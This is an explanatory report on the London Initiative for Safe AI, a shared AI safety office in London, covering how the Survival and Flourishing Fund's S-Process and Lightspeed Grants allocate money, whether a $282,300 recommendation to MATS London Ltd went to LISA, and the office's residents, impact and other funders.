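# Survival and Flourishing Fund recommendations to the London Initiative for Safe AI

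## What is the London Initiative for Safe AI, and how do Survival and Flourishing Fund recommendations work?

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is a shared office in London for organisations, training programmes and individual researchers working on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It opened in September 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant recommendations for large donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype. SFF's published tables for late 2023 and for 2024 do not list LISA by name. However, in 2023 a sister programme, Lightspeed Grants, recommended $282,300 for MATS London Ltd, and SFF published that recommendation alongside its own. MATS London Ltd is probably the same body as LISA, but this is an inference that still needs to be confirmed with a company record.

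### An office for AI safety in London

James Fox, Mike Brozowski and colleagues introduced LISA in a post on the web forum LessWrong some months after it opened. The six-person team also included Joe Murray, Nina Wolff-Ingham, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith. An advisory board of people from the member organisations helped decide whom to admit.

They argued that the office was needed because many strong graduates of programmes such as MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, could not find one of the few jobs available. They also said that researchers who carried on alone got less done, and that anyone who wanted to start an organisation had to interrupt their work to set up a legal structure that could receive grants. LISA's stated mission was to make advanced AI safer by supporting these individuals and small organisations. It provided desks, meals, meeting rooms, talks and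 help with immigration. Long-term residents paid rates that depended on their circumstances, while a limited number of short-term visitors came free.

Fox and colleagues argued for basing LISA in London because it was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices. It also had many engineers and researchers who wanted to work on AI safety but could not or would not move to California. The British government had hosted the first AI safety summit and set up an AI Safety Institute, and its immigration rules were less strict for visiting researchers than American ones. Fox and colleagues also responded to the concern that the new Institute made LISA redundant, saying that the Institute evaluated frontier models while LISA would house fundamental research. The distinction is less clear than that, since one of LISA's residents, Apollo Research, was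 a partner of the Institute.

The legal body behind the office is Safe AI London Ltd. The Charity Commission's register entry, *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, dates the company to 19 June 2023, with a change of name on 24 October 2023 and registration as a charity only on 14 January 2025. *Safe Ai London Ltd*, a page on the company-data site Endole, lists it as limited by guarantee, which means it has no share capital. A later LISA strategy document adopts the language of charity law, describing the mission as advancing AI safety "for the public benefit by supporting education and research". The work itself has changed less, and LISA still called the co-working space its primary project when it advertised for a chief executive after becoming a charity.

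The office was first on Commercial Road in east London, then moved to larger premises around Old Street and Shoreditch. The charity's registered address is 25 Holywell Row, and the chief executive job that Fox posted was at Old Street. According to La Vie Zine's *AI Safety Nonprofit Takes 82K SF At BlackRock's King's Cross Campus* (2026), LISA has agreed to take a much larger space, six floors totalling 82,000 square feet, in a building under development at King's Cross, and expects to move in during 2027.

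### Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

SFF describes itself in *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* as a "virtual fund". It has no endowment of its own, but collects applications and organises their evaluation so that donors can decide where to give. Tallinn is the main donor and in some rounds the only one. In the second half of 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, was a second funder.

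The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows that the sums grew about tenfold, from $2.01 million in the first listed round, in late 2019, to $21.29 million for the second half of 2023, including the Lightspeed money. For 2026, the fund estimated $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds.

### How the S-Process arrives at an amount

SFF's procedure, the S-Process (short for "Simulation Process"), begins with a written application. Since 2024, applicants have also had to request a Speculation Grant, a faster grant that SFF can make before the round ends. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) introduced this requirement "for the first time", so it did not apply to 2023 applicants.

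Speculation Grants come from individuals whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls Speculators. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* reported about 40 Speculators in early 2025, with about $20 million to give between them, all of it from Tallinn. A Speculator can approve a grant alone, in principle within a week of the request. The grant is rated in the later round, and the Speculator's budget grows or shrinks with the rating. The grant works as an advance on any recommendation from that round. If a Speculator has already given $Y and the round's recommendation is $Z, SFF recommends a further max(0, $Z − $Y). An applicant with an advance of $50,000 and a recommendation of $80,000 gets $30,000 more. If the recommendation is $20,000, the applicant keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing further.

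Recommenders, whom SFF and the funders choose anew for each round, do the main evaluation. There were six in the second half of 2023 and twelve in 2024. For every application, each Recommender draws a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given how much the applicant already has. The curve normally falls, because the first $100,000 may keep a project alive, while the fifth only makes it more comfortable. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), one of the 2024 Recommenders, explained in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that the 2021 software accepted only a value for the first dollar, a point at which further money became useless, and how curved the line was between them. Under that design, asking for $500,000 almost automatically made it easier to get the first $100,000. By 2024, Recommenders could build the curve from straight segments,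 so they could rate the first $100,000 very highly and the rest at close to nothing.

An algorithm turns the curves into funding amounts. The funder gives each Recommender a notional budget, and the Recommenders take turns until the budgets run out. At each turn, one Recommender's next $1,000 goes to the applicant that ranks highest on that person's curves, after counting everything allocated in earlier turns.

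In this invented example, two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, rate three applicants: an office, a course and a laboratory. Each turn is $10,000, to keep the example short. Ana and Ben score how much good each applicant's first, second and third $10,000 would do, and neither sees any value in a fourth.

| Applicant (invented) | Ana: 1st, 2nd, 3rd $10,000 | Ben: 1st, 2nd, 3rd $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 10, 8, 5 | 2, 1, 0 |
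| Course | 7, 4, 1 | 6, 5, 3 |
| Laboratory | 3, 2, 1 | 9, 7, 4 |

Suppose that the funder gives Ana $40,000 and Ben $30,000, and Ana goes first. She gives $10,000 to the office (10), and Ben gives $10,000 to the laboratory (9). Ana gives to the office again (8), and Ben to the laboratory (7). Ana then gives to the course (7), which she prefers to a third $10,000 for the office (5). Ben also gives to the course, because he values its second $10,000 (5) more than the laboratory's third (4), and this uses up his budget. Ana gives her last $10,000 to the office (5). The office ends with $30,000, and the course and the laboratory with $20,000 each.

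Ben saw almost no value in funding the office, but it still received more than the laboratory because Ana wanted it badly. SFF intends the system to work this way. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) noted that it tends to favour applicants whom at least one Recommender is excited to fund, and that its results do not represent the group's average opinion. Mowshowitz concluded that applicants need to find a champion. The budgets the funder chooses also affect the result. If Ana had received $30,000 and Ben $40,000, Ben would have had the last turn, and $10,000 would have gone to the laboratory instead of the office.

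In a real round, the Recommenders run this calculation many times until their last meeting ends. Between runs, they compare curves, vote on which disagreements to discuss, and revise their curves. Tallinn draws his own curves to show how much he values letting each Recommender allocate the next dollar, and he can make final adjustments after seeing the results. The 2024 round added an artificial participant whose curves were the equal-weighted average of everyone else's, which gave broadly liked applicants a little money even if no Recommender strongly backed them.

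The arithmetic is exact, but it relies on hurried judgements. Mowshowitz had to rate well over 100 applications, with about $1 million depending on his ratings. He read most applications once and looked selectively at the supporting documents. He was most confident when someone he trusted ran the project or vouched for it, and he conceded that this favours insiders. He also gave lower ratings to "anything meta or any form of talent funnel", partly because he expected other Recommenders to rate such projects highly. LISA, as a shared office that supports other people's research, fits that description fairly closely, though he did not mention it and was only one of twelve Recommenders.

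### How Lightspeed Grants differed

Lightspeed Grants was a separate programme with its own judges, run by Lightcone Infrastructure, a Californian non-profit. *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (Habryka, 2023) announced it in June 2023, with Tallinn as primary funder and a budget of $5 million. The programme was meant to speed up funding, because existing grantmakers could take months to reply and donors often waited to see whether someone else would pay first. The application was designed to take an hour or two, and Lightspeed aimed to answer within 60 days. Applicants in a hurry could ask for a reply within 14 days, in which case SFF's Speculators could fund them from their own budgets.

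About five evaluators judged the applications. Like SFF's Recommenders, they drew marginal value curves and funders set their budgets, but they did not take turns allocating money. Instead, the algorithm calculated what each evaluator would fund if nobody else were taking part, then refunded any overlap. For example, if four evaluators each gave an applicant the same $1,000, each got $750 back. The refunds went to each evaluator's next choices, and the process repeated until almost nothing was left to refund. Evaluators who agreed about an applicant therefore shared the cost, whereas in the S-Process the first one to reach the applicant pays.

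SFF's round for the second half of 2023 ran at the same time as Lightspeed's, with different Recommenders but many of the same applicants and the same largest funder. The two groups could easily have paid for the same project twice, so Lightspeed settled its amounts first and SFF took them as inputs. In the invented example, suppose Lightspeed had already recommended $20,000 for the office. Ana and Ben would then start from the third $10,000 on their curves for it. Taking turns with their original budgets, they would now give $10,000 to the office and $30,000 each to the course and the laboratory. The office would still get $30,000 in total, and the $20,000 SFF saved would go to the other two.

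A zero in SFF's own column can therefore mean either that the Recommenders thought little of an applicant or that they thought Lightspeed had already given it enough. At Tallinn's request, the Survival and Flourishing Fund printed both sets of figures in one table. Lightspeed accounted for $9.62 million of the recommendations and SFF's own process for $9.16 million.

### From a recommendation to a payment

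These figures do not confirm that any money was paid. SFF describes its recommendations as non-binding, and its tables show what is "meant to be granted". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) warned that some listed grants might never happen if Tallinn found them too difficult or slow to finalise. He could also make grants that the process had not endorsed.

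Speculation Grants can make the intended payment very different from the recommended amount, even when everything goes to plan. In the 2024 table, one laboratory at the Australian National University has a recommendation of $32,000 and a Speculation Grant of $480,000, but it was meant to receive only the $480,000. In the 2023 table, the conference venue Wytham Abbey has a Lightspeed recommendation of $76,000, all in the second of the programme's two Tranches, or instalments. A Speculation Grant of $275,000 offset that entire recommendation. Only an organisation's accounts, or those of whoever received the money on its behalf, can show what it actually received.

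Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) grants often go to a registered charity that takes in the money on a project's behalf, listed in SFF's tables as the receiving charity. Under its current rules, SFF accepts a non-profit only if it or its host has charitable status. This is largely because of American tax law. SFF pays most of its Speculation Grants out of a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends gifts after handing the money over to charity. Such funds and private foundations commonly require the recipient to be a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, according to Ashgro, which receives grants for several projects in SFF's tables. Setting up a public charity is slow and expensive, so small projects use the status of an existing one, an arrangement known as fiscal sponsorship.

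Besides forwarding the money, the sponsor handles tax filings and financial reports, usually for a percentage of the grant. It must also supervise the spending, and the Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) warns that a sponsor can lose its own tax-exempt status if it fails to do so and the project breaks the rules. A related body, Survival and Flourishing Corp, can pay companies directly, and the 2023 table has "N/A" in place of a receiving charity for a few recipients, including Apollo Research. Lightspeed offered sponsorship through Hack Club Bank to successful applicants who had no sponsor.

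LISA hoped to sponsor new organisations in this way itself, but in 2023 it was a company without charitable status, so a grant from a donor-advised fund would have had to go through a charity. The row for MATS London Ltd lists the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative as the intermediary, a Californian charity that also received money for MATS.

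## How much was recommended for LISA, and under what name?

The $282,300 recommended for MATS London Ltd is the only likely match for LISA in SFF's tables for late 2023, 2024, 2025 and the main round of 2026. If MATS London Ltd was a different company from LISA, these tables list no recommendations for LISA.

### The row for MATS London Ltd

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table for the second half of 2023 has four columns for money. Three of them are for Tallinn, who gave through Lightspeed, through SFF and through Survival and Flourishing Corp, and one is for the Future of Life Institute. The row for MATS London Ltd has these entries:

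| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn via Lightspeed Grants | $282,300 ($185,300) |
| Future of Life Institute | $0 |
| Jaan Tallinn via SFF | $0 |
| Jaan Tallinn via Survival and Flourishing Corp | $0 |
| Receiving charity | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative |
| Purpose | General support of MATS London Ltd |

The figure in brackets is the first Tranche, which is included in the $282,300, so the second Tranche was $282,300 − $185,300 = $97,000. (SFF's note on the table reverses this subtraction, which would give a negative number.) About two thirds of the $282,300 was in the first Tranche. The split varied widely between recipients. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had nothing in the first Tranche, while the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had its whole Lightspeed recommendation there.

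The row has no Speculation Grant, so there was no advance to deduct from either Tranche, and the intended payment was the full $282,300. That was the ninth-largest Lightspeed recommendation in the table and about 3% of the programme's total.

As in other rows, the zero in the SFF column may reflect the Lightspeed money or a low rating, but MATS London Ltd may instead have applied only to Lightspeed.

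The recipient can spend general support as it sees fit, so the row does not tie the grant to rent, salaries or a particular group of researchers. The row still gives more detail than those of most recipients that had only Lightspeed money, for which SFF printed the placeholder "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement" instead of a charity and a purpose.

### Evidence that MATS London Ltd became LISA

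Safe AI London Ltd (company number 14942848) had a different name for its first four months, until October 2023. The Charity Commission's register cites the change-of-name certificate but does not give the earlier name. Endole's page lists neither the earlier name nor the change.

Lightspeed's application deadline was 6 July 2023, 17 days after the company was formed, so anyone who applied on its behalf that summer would have used its original name. The funders could easily have kept that name in their records. A change from "MATS London" to "Safe AI London" would also have made sense for an office that housed several organisations besides MATS.

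The overlap in leadership is also consistent with this. MATS's staff profiles *Ryan Kidd* and *Christian Smith* describe Kidd and Smith as co-executive directors of MATS and co-founders of LISA. Both have also been directors of Safe AI London Ltd. If the heads of MATS set up a London company in June 2023, "MATS London Ltd" would have been an obvious name for it.

The other evidence is weaker. Until March 2024, Safe AI London Ltd's registered address was "Lisa, Techspace, 38-40 Commercial Road", which connects the company with LISA's first office but not with the name MATS London. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative received money for both MATS and MATS London Ltd, which suggests a link between the two, but it also received money for unrelated projects, such as the Oxford China Policy Lab.

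MATS London Ltd could plausibly have been a separate company. MATS was active in London before LISA opened. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, granted $245,000 to Conjecture, a London AI company, for a London extension of MATS's third cohort (*Conjecture*, 2023). MATS might then have wanted a British company of its own to employ staff or sign leases. It also still uses the name, long after LISA became a separate charity. MATS's *Keivan Navaie* describes Navaie as a research manager "at MATS London". Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, list the MATS extension among the programmes in the office but do not mention a company called MATS London.

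This alternative needs more coincidences, though. MATS or people close to it would have had to set up a second London company at about the same time, and Safe AI London Ltd would have had to start under a third name. The only company Endole lists as sharing a director with Safe AI London Ltd is J D Fox Consulting Limited. A separate MATS London Ltd with Kidd or Smith on its board should also appear there, unless it had closed or Endole's list is incomplete. It could also have had different directors.

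MATS London Ltd was probably the original name of LISA's company. The October 2023 certificate would settle this, since such certificates give both the old and new names. Without it, the match is an inference, and so is any statement that Tallinn's money was recommended for LISA.

### From company to charity

Safe AI London Ltd was run quite differently in 2023 from how it is run now, whatever MATS London Ltd was. Its early directors included Kidd, Smith, Fox and Brozowski, all members of the team that founded LISA. On 25 July 2024 the company adopted new articles (its governing rules), and Smith, Fox and Brozowski resigned as directors the same day. Companies House, the British company registry, registered a further amendment on 10 January 2025, and the Charity Commission accepted the company as a charity four days later.

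The charity has five trustees. Charles Ciumei, a senior barrister, chairs the board, and the others are David Norman, Andrew Sutton, Kidd and Adam Gleave of FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation. Kidd is the only one of the four founders still on the board. The articles now commit the charity to advancing education in AI safety, including through research and public debate, and to protecting the public by contributing to the safe development, use and regulation of AI.

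These commitments came too late to govern the Lightspeed money, even if it was meant for LISA.

### Rounds after 2023

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 table has no row for LISA, Safe AI London or MATS London. It lists $580,000 for Safe AI Forum, a different organisation connected with the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) lists applicants that could use more money than Tallinn was giving. To produce the list, SFF reran the calculation with an extra $5 million and then with an extra $10 million. It included only additional amounts of at least $100,000 or at least a tenth of the applicant's request. MATS is on the list, with $220,000 under the smaller increase and $440,000 under the larger, but LISA is not.

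Tallinn also made grants in 2024 through SFF's Initiative Committee, a small group that includes him, two SFF advisers and some anonymous voters. The committee chooses projects itself and does not take applications. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* lists 28 grants for that year, totalling about $16.6 million, and none was for LISA.

LISA is also absent from the 2025 results. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) covers $34.33 million of recommendations, including a new kind, matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. It lists neither an ordinary recommendation nor a matching pledge for LISA. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), for which SFF simulated as much as $15 million in extra funding, doesn't list LISA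 either.

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's full list of grants, the 2026 Main Round again has no row for LISA. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined Tallinn as a funder for that round, and SFF expected to distribute $63.64 million from it, more than twice the top of its estimate. SFF also planned three themed rounds for 2026, but as of November its home page had announced final results only for the Main Round.

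Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists two other rounds, but neither is likely to include a recommendation for LISA. One took place in the first half of 2023, before the office opened. The other, in 2024, was only for work on safety mechanisms built into computer hardware.

SFF's Recommenders did not necessarily turn LISA down. The tables list only successful applicants, so LISA may never have applied. In 2024 and 2025, SFF guaranteed an evaluation only to applicants whose request for a Speculation Grant had succeeded, so an application from LISA could have failed at that stage. SFF also warned that it might add grants to its tables later. The Singapore AI Safety Hub received a recommendation of $336,000 in 2025 and a larger one in 2026, so SFF was not refusing to fund local AI safety centres in general.

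### Grants to Apollo Research and MATS

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models pursue hidden goals, and MATS itself both used LISA's office. Both appear repeatedly in the same tables, with much larger grants than the one for MATS London Ltd. These grants were not for LISA, but some of the money may have reached it indirectly, since long-term residents paid for their space.

The 2023 table lists $277,169 for Apollo Research through Lightspeed, $490,000 through SFF and $115,331 through Survival and Flourishing Corp, a total of $882,500. The SFF entry also shows a $490,000 Speculation Grant in brackets. This was an advance of the recommended amount, so it does not add to the total.

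MATS is listed under its older name, SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, in a separate row from MATS London Ltd. Lightspeed recommended $297,818 for it, all in the second Tranche, and SFF recommended $48,000 in its own round. MATS had already been promised a Speculation Grant of $885,000 before either process finished.

Under SFF's rules, a Speculation Grant counts against both the round's recommendation and the second Lightspeed Tranche, which together came to $345,818. The Speculation Grant was larger, so it replaced them both, and the intended payment was $885,000. Adding up every figure in the row would give $1,230,818, which counts $345,818 twice.

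A Speculation Grant does not replace a first Lightspeed Tranche. Orthogonal, another AI safety research group, had a Lightspeed recommendation of $493,000, with $438,000 of it in the first Tranche, and a Speculation Grant of $275,000. The grant replaced only the remaining $55,000 of the recommendation, so Orthogonal's intended total was $438,000 + $275,000 = $713,000.

SFF intended MATS to have $885,000. That was more than two and a half times what the evaluators later recommended, so it is a poor guide to how highly they rated the programme.

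In 2024, SFF recommended $251,000 for Apollo Research and $639,000 for MATS. It deducted their Speculation Grants, of $10,000 and $55,000 respectively, which left $241,000 to be paid to Apollo Research and $584,000 to MATS. The table below gives the intended totals for each round, including any advances.

| Round | LISA | Apollo Research | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023, with Lightspeed | $282,300 if MATS London Ltd is LISA, otherwise none | $882,500 | $885,000 |
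| 2024 | None | $251,000 | $639,000 |
| 2025 | None | None | $289,000 |
| 2026 Main Round | None | $315,000 | None |

All of these sums came from Tallinn except in 2026, when $306,000 of Apollo Research's $315,000 came from Moskovitz. Across the four rounds, MATS was due $1,813,000, more than six times the amount for MATS London Ltd. Counting the grants to residents as support for LISA would overstate that support most in 2023, when MATS London Ltd accounts for only 14% of the three rows' combined $2,049,800.

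## What did the money pay for, and who worked in the office?

The $282,300 for MATS London Ltd was general support, so SFF's table doesn't show what it paid for, and no other published record links the money to particular costs. LISA has described its work in some detail, but several funders paid for that work together.

In an appeal on Manifund, a website where projects look for donors, LISA stated that Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants had funded its first six months. MATS London Ltd is the only Lightspeed recipient in SFF's table that fits, which makes it more likely that LISA and MATS London Ltd were the same body. This is still an inference, because the appeal doesn't name that company or give an amount. Two of LISA's staff had also come from MATS's London operation, where Brozowski had managed the business side and Murray had been an operations generalist.

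If the $282,300 went to LISA, it probably helped cover costs from September 2023 to early 2024. LISA estimated that its staff and a basic office for 120 researchers would cost $1.22 million for the year after that. At that rate, $282,300 would have lasted just under three months. It probably lasted longer, because the first office was smaller.

### What LISA provided

Residents could use their desks at any hour, and the meals included lunch and dinner. Staff helped with visas and handled accommodation and office logistics. Early speakers included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind.

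At first, LISA had four kinds of member: affiliates, visitors, residents and organisations. LISA's *Membership overview*, a later version of the rules, lists only two. Visiting members mostly work elsewhere and reserve a desk when they need one. Organisations can book fixed desks and private offices and run their own programmes in the building.

LISA's events now also reach people who aren't researchers. Its 2026 calendar includes a research talk, a conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill and hackathons held with BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. LISA gave priority to people who did not yet work in AI safety for *How can I make AI go well?*, an evening of talks and networking.

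Two of the services in the original announcement were only plans: fiscal sponsorship for new organisations, and year-long fellowships for researchers who had already done strong work. LISA budgeted for ten fellows at about $100,000 each, but only in the most expensive of three versions of its plan, which had a total budget of $3.74 million a year.

There is no sign that LISA started either service. When LISA advertised for its first chief executive in early 2025, it described the office and the programmes there but did not mention sponsorship or fellowships of its own. This is weak evidence, because a job advert could easily leave out a small scheme.

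### Residents and programmes

The first organisations in the office were Apollo Research, Leap Labs and BlueDot. Apollo Research used it as a regular workplace and, in an undated job listing on Welcome to the Jungle, asked for three to five days a week there. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote in a testimonial for LISA that conversations over meals had led to several research collaborations, and that LISA saved his staff time by organising food and equipment.

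Leap Labs, a small research organisation, found its first full-time research employee through the office. Jessica Rumbelow, who wrote its testimonial, met the recruit there after they took the ARENA course. When BlueDot ran workshops for the British government, it found extra teachers at short notice among the people at LISA. A civil servant working with BlueDot also came in regularly and could ask researchers questions directly.

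Training programmes used the office for weeks or months at a time:

- The MATS extension gave researchers who had finished the main programme more time on their projects. Henry Sleight was the only MATS employee in London for the 4.1 cohort, so MATS relied on LISA for much of the practical support.
- ARENA teaches the technical skills needed for AI safety research in a course that now lasts five weeks.
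- LASR Labs puts participants into teams of three or four, who each write a research paper with an experienced supervisor over 13 weeks.
- PIBBSS and Pivotal run research fellowships.

Individuals also worked in the office, some with independent funding and others as remote workers with links to Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial College London, Anthropic and other institutions. According to ARENA, the office held about 80 to 100 people from outside its course by autumn 2024. In early 2025, LISA counted individual researchers from more than 50 other organisations and universities.

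Apollo Research and ARENA have used the office from the start and were still there in 2026. LASR Labs named both as users of the office when it advertised its January to April 2027 round, also at LISA. It also listed Pivotal, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. The last two differ from the early users, who were mostly technical. A reader of the original announcement had asked for more room for policy researchers, and Fox, Brozowski and colleagues replied that they had no fixed quota.

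It is less clear who has left. ARENA still listed BlueDot and PIBBSS as users in autumn 2025, along with Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organisations. BlueDot held events at LISA in 2026, but that doesn't show its staff still worked there. Leap Labs doesn't appear in the lists of users from 2025 and 2026, and the MATS extension doesn't appear in those after early 2025. However, these lists only give examples and may leave out some residents.

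### Why a shared office?

LISA's founders wanted it to make up for the jobs, colleagues and administrative support that graduates of training programmes lacked. Fox and colleagues argued that an ordinary office was unsuitable because researchers could not talk freely there about sensitive work or find someone to spend ten minutes criticising an idea. New organisations also needed contacts to find co-founders and employees, and they were too small to attract good speakers.

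A shared office clearly provides colleagues and takes over some of the administration. It does less about the shortage of jobs. Someone may hear about a vacancy over lunch, as the Leap Labs recruit perhaps did, but an employer still needs money to create the post. LISA's fellowships would have paid researchers directly, and fiscal sponsorship would have spared new organisations much of the legal work. These parts of the plan best matched two of the three problems, but they seem not to have happened.

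Fox and colleagues also argued that the government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) did not make LISA redundant, because the two would work together and researchers benefit from having a choice of places to work.

The distinction between LISA's fundamental research and the Institute's testing of models has weakened. The Institute now has an alignment team, and members of that team and of its model transparency team have supervised projects at LASR Labs. But this also supports the claim that the two would work together. Institute staff have given talks to ARENA participants at LISA, and the Institute has hired LISA residents. The objection looks weak, because people who work for themselves or for small organisations still need a workplace even when there is a government employer.

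### Who chose the residents

LISA's advisory board, research director (Fox) and operations director (Brozowski) jointly decided on membership applications. The board included Hobbhahn, Rumbelow, Sleight and Callum McDougall, the founder of ARENA.

The board members knew the field and would have to share an office with anyone they admitted, so they had good reason to choose carefully. They also had their own interests, and could have favoured a collaborator or a likely recruit, or turned away someone whose approach to AI safety seemed misguided. There is no evidence that anyone did so. LISA also used the board to keep its members happy, and held frequent meetings to check that the office met their needs.

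The overlap went beyond the board. Fox was also ARENA's director in 2024, so he helped run both the office and one of the programmes that used it. Kidd and Smith led MATS while serving as unpaid directors of LISA.

LISA's stated safeguards mostly concerned research quality. Residents needed a good track record or a convincing reference, and LISA asked mentors, PhD supervisors and employers for advice. It promised to support a wide range of research approaches, guard against groupthink and regularly review whether residents' work still belonged there. These measures would make it harder to admit a weak researcher as a favour. But neither the announcement nor the Manifund appeal mentions a rule requiring board members to step aside when they have a personal or commercial interest in an application.

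LISA has since changed who is responsible. According to the 2025 job advert, the new chief executive would coordinate admissions and report to the trustees. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* now lists six trustees, after Connor Campbell joined the other five in March 2026. Kidd is still one of them, so MATS still has a link to the board that oversees the office.

### Did the office make a difference?

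Sleight made the most direct claim, writing that the 4.1 extension "would not have been possible without LISA". He reported that participants got more done in the office, that many found collaborators there and that one took a job with a member organisation. MATS had run an extension in London for its previous cohort, before LISA opened, so it might have found another building. Sleight was well placed to know how much harder that would have been, but he also sat on LISA's advisory board. Board members wrote four of the five testimonials that LISA published from organisations and programmes.

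LISA also collected comments from people outside the board. It quotes Nanda as saying that two researchers he mentored, Arthur Conmy and McDougall, did "fantastic work" while using the office. He singled out their paper *Copy Suppression*, about a component of a language model that lowers the probability of certain words. Adam Gleave of FAR AI, who later became a LISA trustee, visited for several days. He was impressed by the number of talented junior researchers and thought LISA was helping the British AI safety community grow. His colleague Joseph Miller said he was building on a paper by Conmy and could ask Conmy about it at LISA.

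In its Manifund appeal, LISA listed five recent papers by people based mainly in its offices. Four came out in September 2023, the month LISA opened, and *Copy Suppression* came out in October. Most of the research must have been done before the office opened, so the list shows that LISA attracted productive people but gives little evidence about whether the office made them productive.

The programmes have published more systematic figures. At the end of each course, ARENA asks participants how valuable it was to be at LISA and whether they have a job in AI safety.

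| ARENA round | Participants | Value of being at LISA, out of 10 | Full-time AI safety jobs or offers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2024 | 33 | 8.9 | 4 |
| September–October 2025 | 27 | 9.7 | 4 |
| January–February 2026 | 29 | 9.9 | None reported |
| May–June 2026 | 26 | 9.4 | 6 |

Participants gave very high ratings and often mentioned meals with researchers as the reason. The main complaint came in summer 2026, when four of the 26 had trouble concentrating because the office was so crowded.

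The job figures are much harder to credit to the office. ARENA acknowledged that all six people with jobs in summer 2026 had secured them before the course began. Some of the four offers it counted in autumn 2025 may have been for people continuing in work they already had. Two participants in summer 2026 were being considered for jobs as a direct result of being at ARENA and LISA, which is better evidence of LISA's influence. ARENA reported one such case from the previous round. Even these participants might have found the same openings if ARENA had held the course elsewhere.

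LASR Labs says that 90% of its former participants have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but doesn't say how many people that figure covers or how many were already in the field. It reported that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted half the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. Elsewhere it counts three papers at the main NeurIPS conference that year. If these are the same papers, the cohort produced only about six.

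MATS reported that 61% of participants in the 2024 extension that followed 4.1 were working full-time on AI safety within five months. That cohort had 36 people, some in Berkeley and others remote, so the figure doesn't separate those who used LISA from those who didn't.

None of these figures shows what would have happened without the office. The programmes choose people who are likely to succeed anyway. ARENA had 571 applications for its summer 2026 round, and eight of the 26 who finished had already worked or done research in AI safety. Participants also received teaching, mentoring and introductions from the programmes, and Apollo Research and MATS had SFF grants of their own. The testimonials are selective too, because they come from people who chose to use the office, and LISA chose which ones to publish.

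A reader of ARENA's 2024 results asked what would have happened without the programme, and whether the four people with jobs had found them at organisations based in LISA. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 people who completed AI safety fellowships, does not establish how many would have entered the field without one. Estimating this for LISA would require a comparison group, such as applicants it nearly admitted but turned away for lack of space.

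## Who else funded LISA, and how large was the part from Jaan Tallinn?

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is LISA's largest known funder. Between November 2023 and March 2025 it announced four grants worth about $3.44 million, twelve times Lightspeed's $282,300 for MATS London Ltd. If Open Philanthropy paid all four in full and MATS London Ltd is LISA, Tallinn provided about 8% of the published grant money up to March 2025.

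### Open Philanthropy's grants

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | $237,000 | General support |
| March 2024 | £640,000 ($821,248) | A London coworking space, over two years |
| July 2024 | £563,600 ($739,105) | General support |
| March 2025 | £1,268,000 ($1,647,005) | General support |

Open Philanthropy made the first grant under its programme on risks from advanced AI. The other three came under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", which pays for the people and institutions that work on such risks. This capacity-building programme suits a shared office better than a research programme does. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) includes "infrastructural support for AI safety initiatives" in its description of LISA, a phrase missing from the earlier descriptions.

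Most of Open Philanthropy's money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures has its own entries for the $237,000 and for the two later general support grants (*London Initiative for Safe AI*, 2024; *London Initiative for Safe AI*, 2025). The amounts match Open Philanthropy's, but the entries largely repeat its wording and give only award dates, so they don't show when the money arrived.

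The 2024 grants were roughly enough for the basic office in LISA's Manifund appeal, at $1.22 million a year, but not for the "core" version with subsidised space, at $2.28 million. Half of the two-year coworking grant, about $411,000, plus the July grant comes to $1.15 million. This assumes that the July grant was meant to last a year, which Open Philanthropy didn't specify. If it was, LISA had no money from its main funder for fellowships, which would explain why they seem never to have started.

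### Did Open Philanthropy pay both 2024 grants?

Open Philanthropy wrote that the July 2024 grant "follows our November 2023 support" and didn't mention the larger coworking grant from only four months earlier, so the July grant may have replaced that one. If it did, adding the two would overstate LISA's funding by as much as $821,248.

Open Philanthropy was more likely referring only to the previous grant for general support. Its description of the March 2025 grant likewise mentions July 2024 and nothing earlier. Open Philanthropy also still listed the coworking grant as related to the March 2025 one. If the coworking grant had been cancelled, Open Philanthropy might have removed it by then, though people often neglect old database entries.

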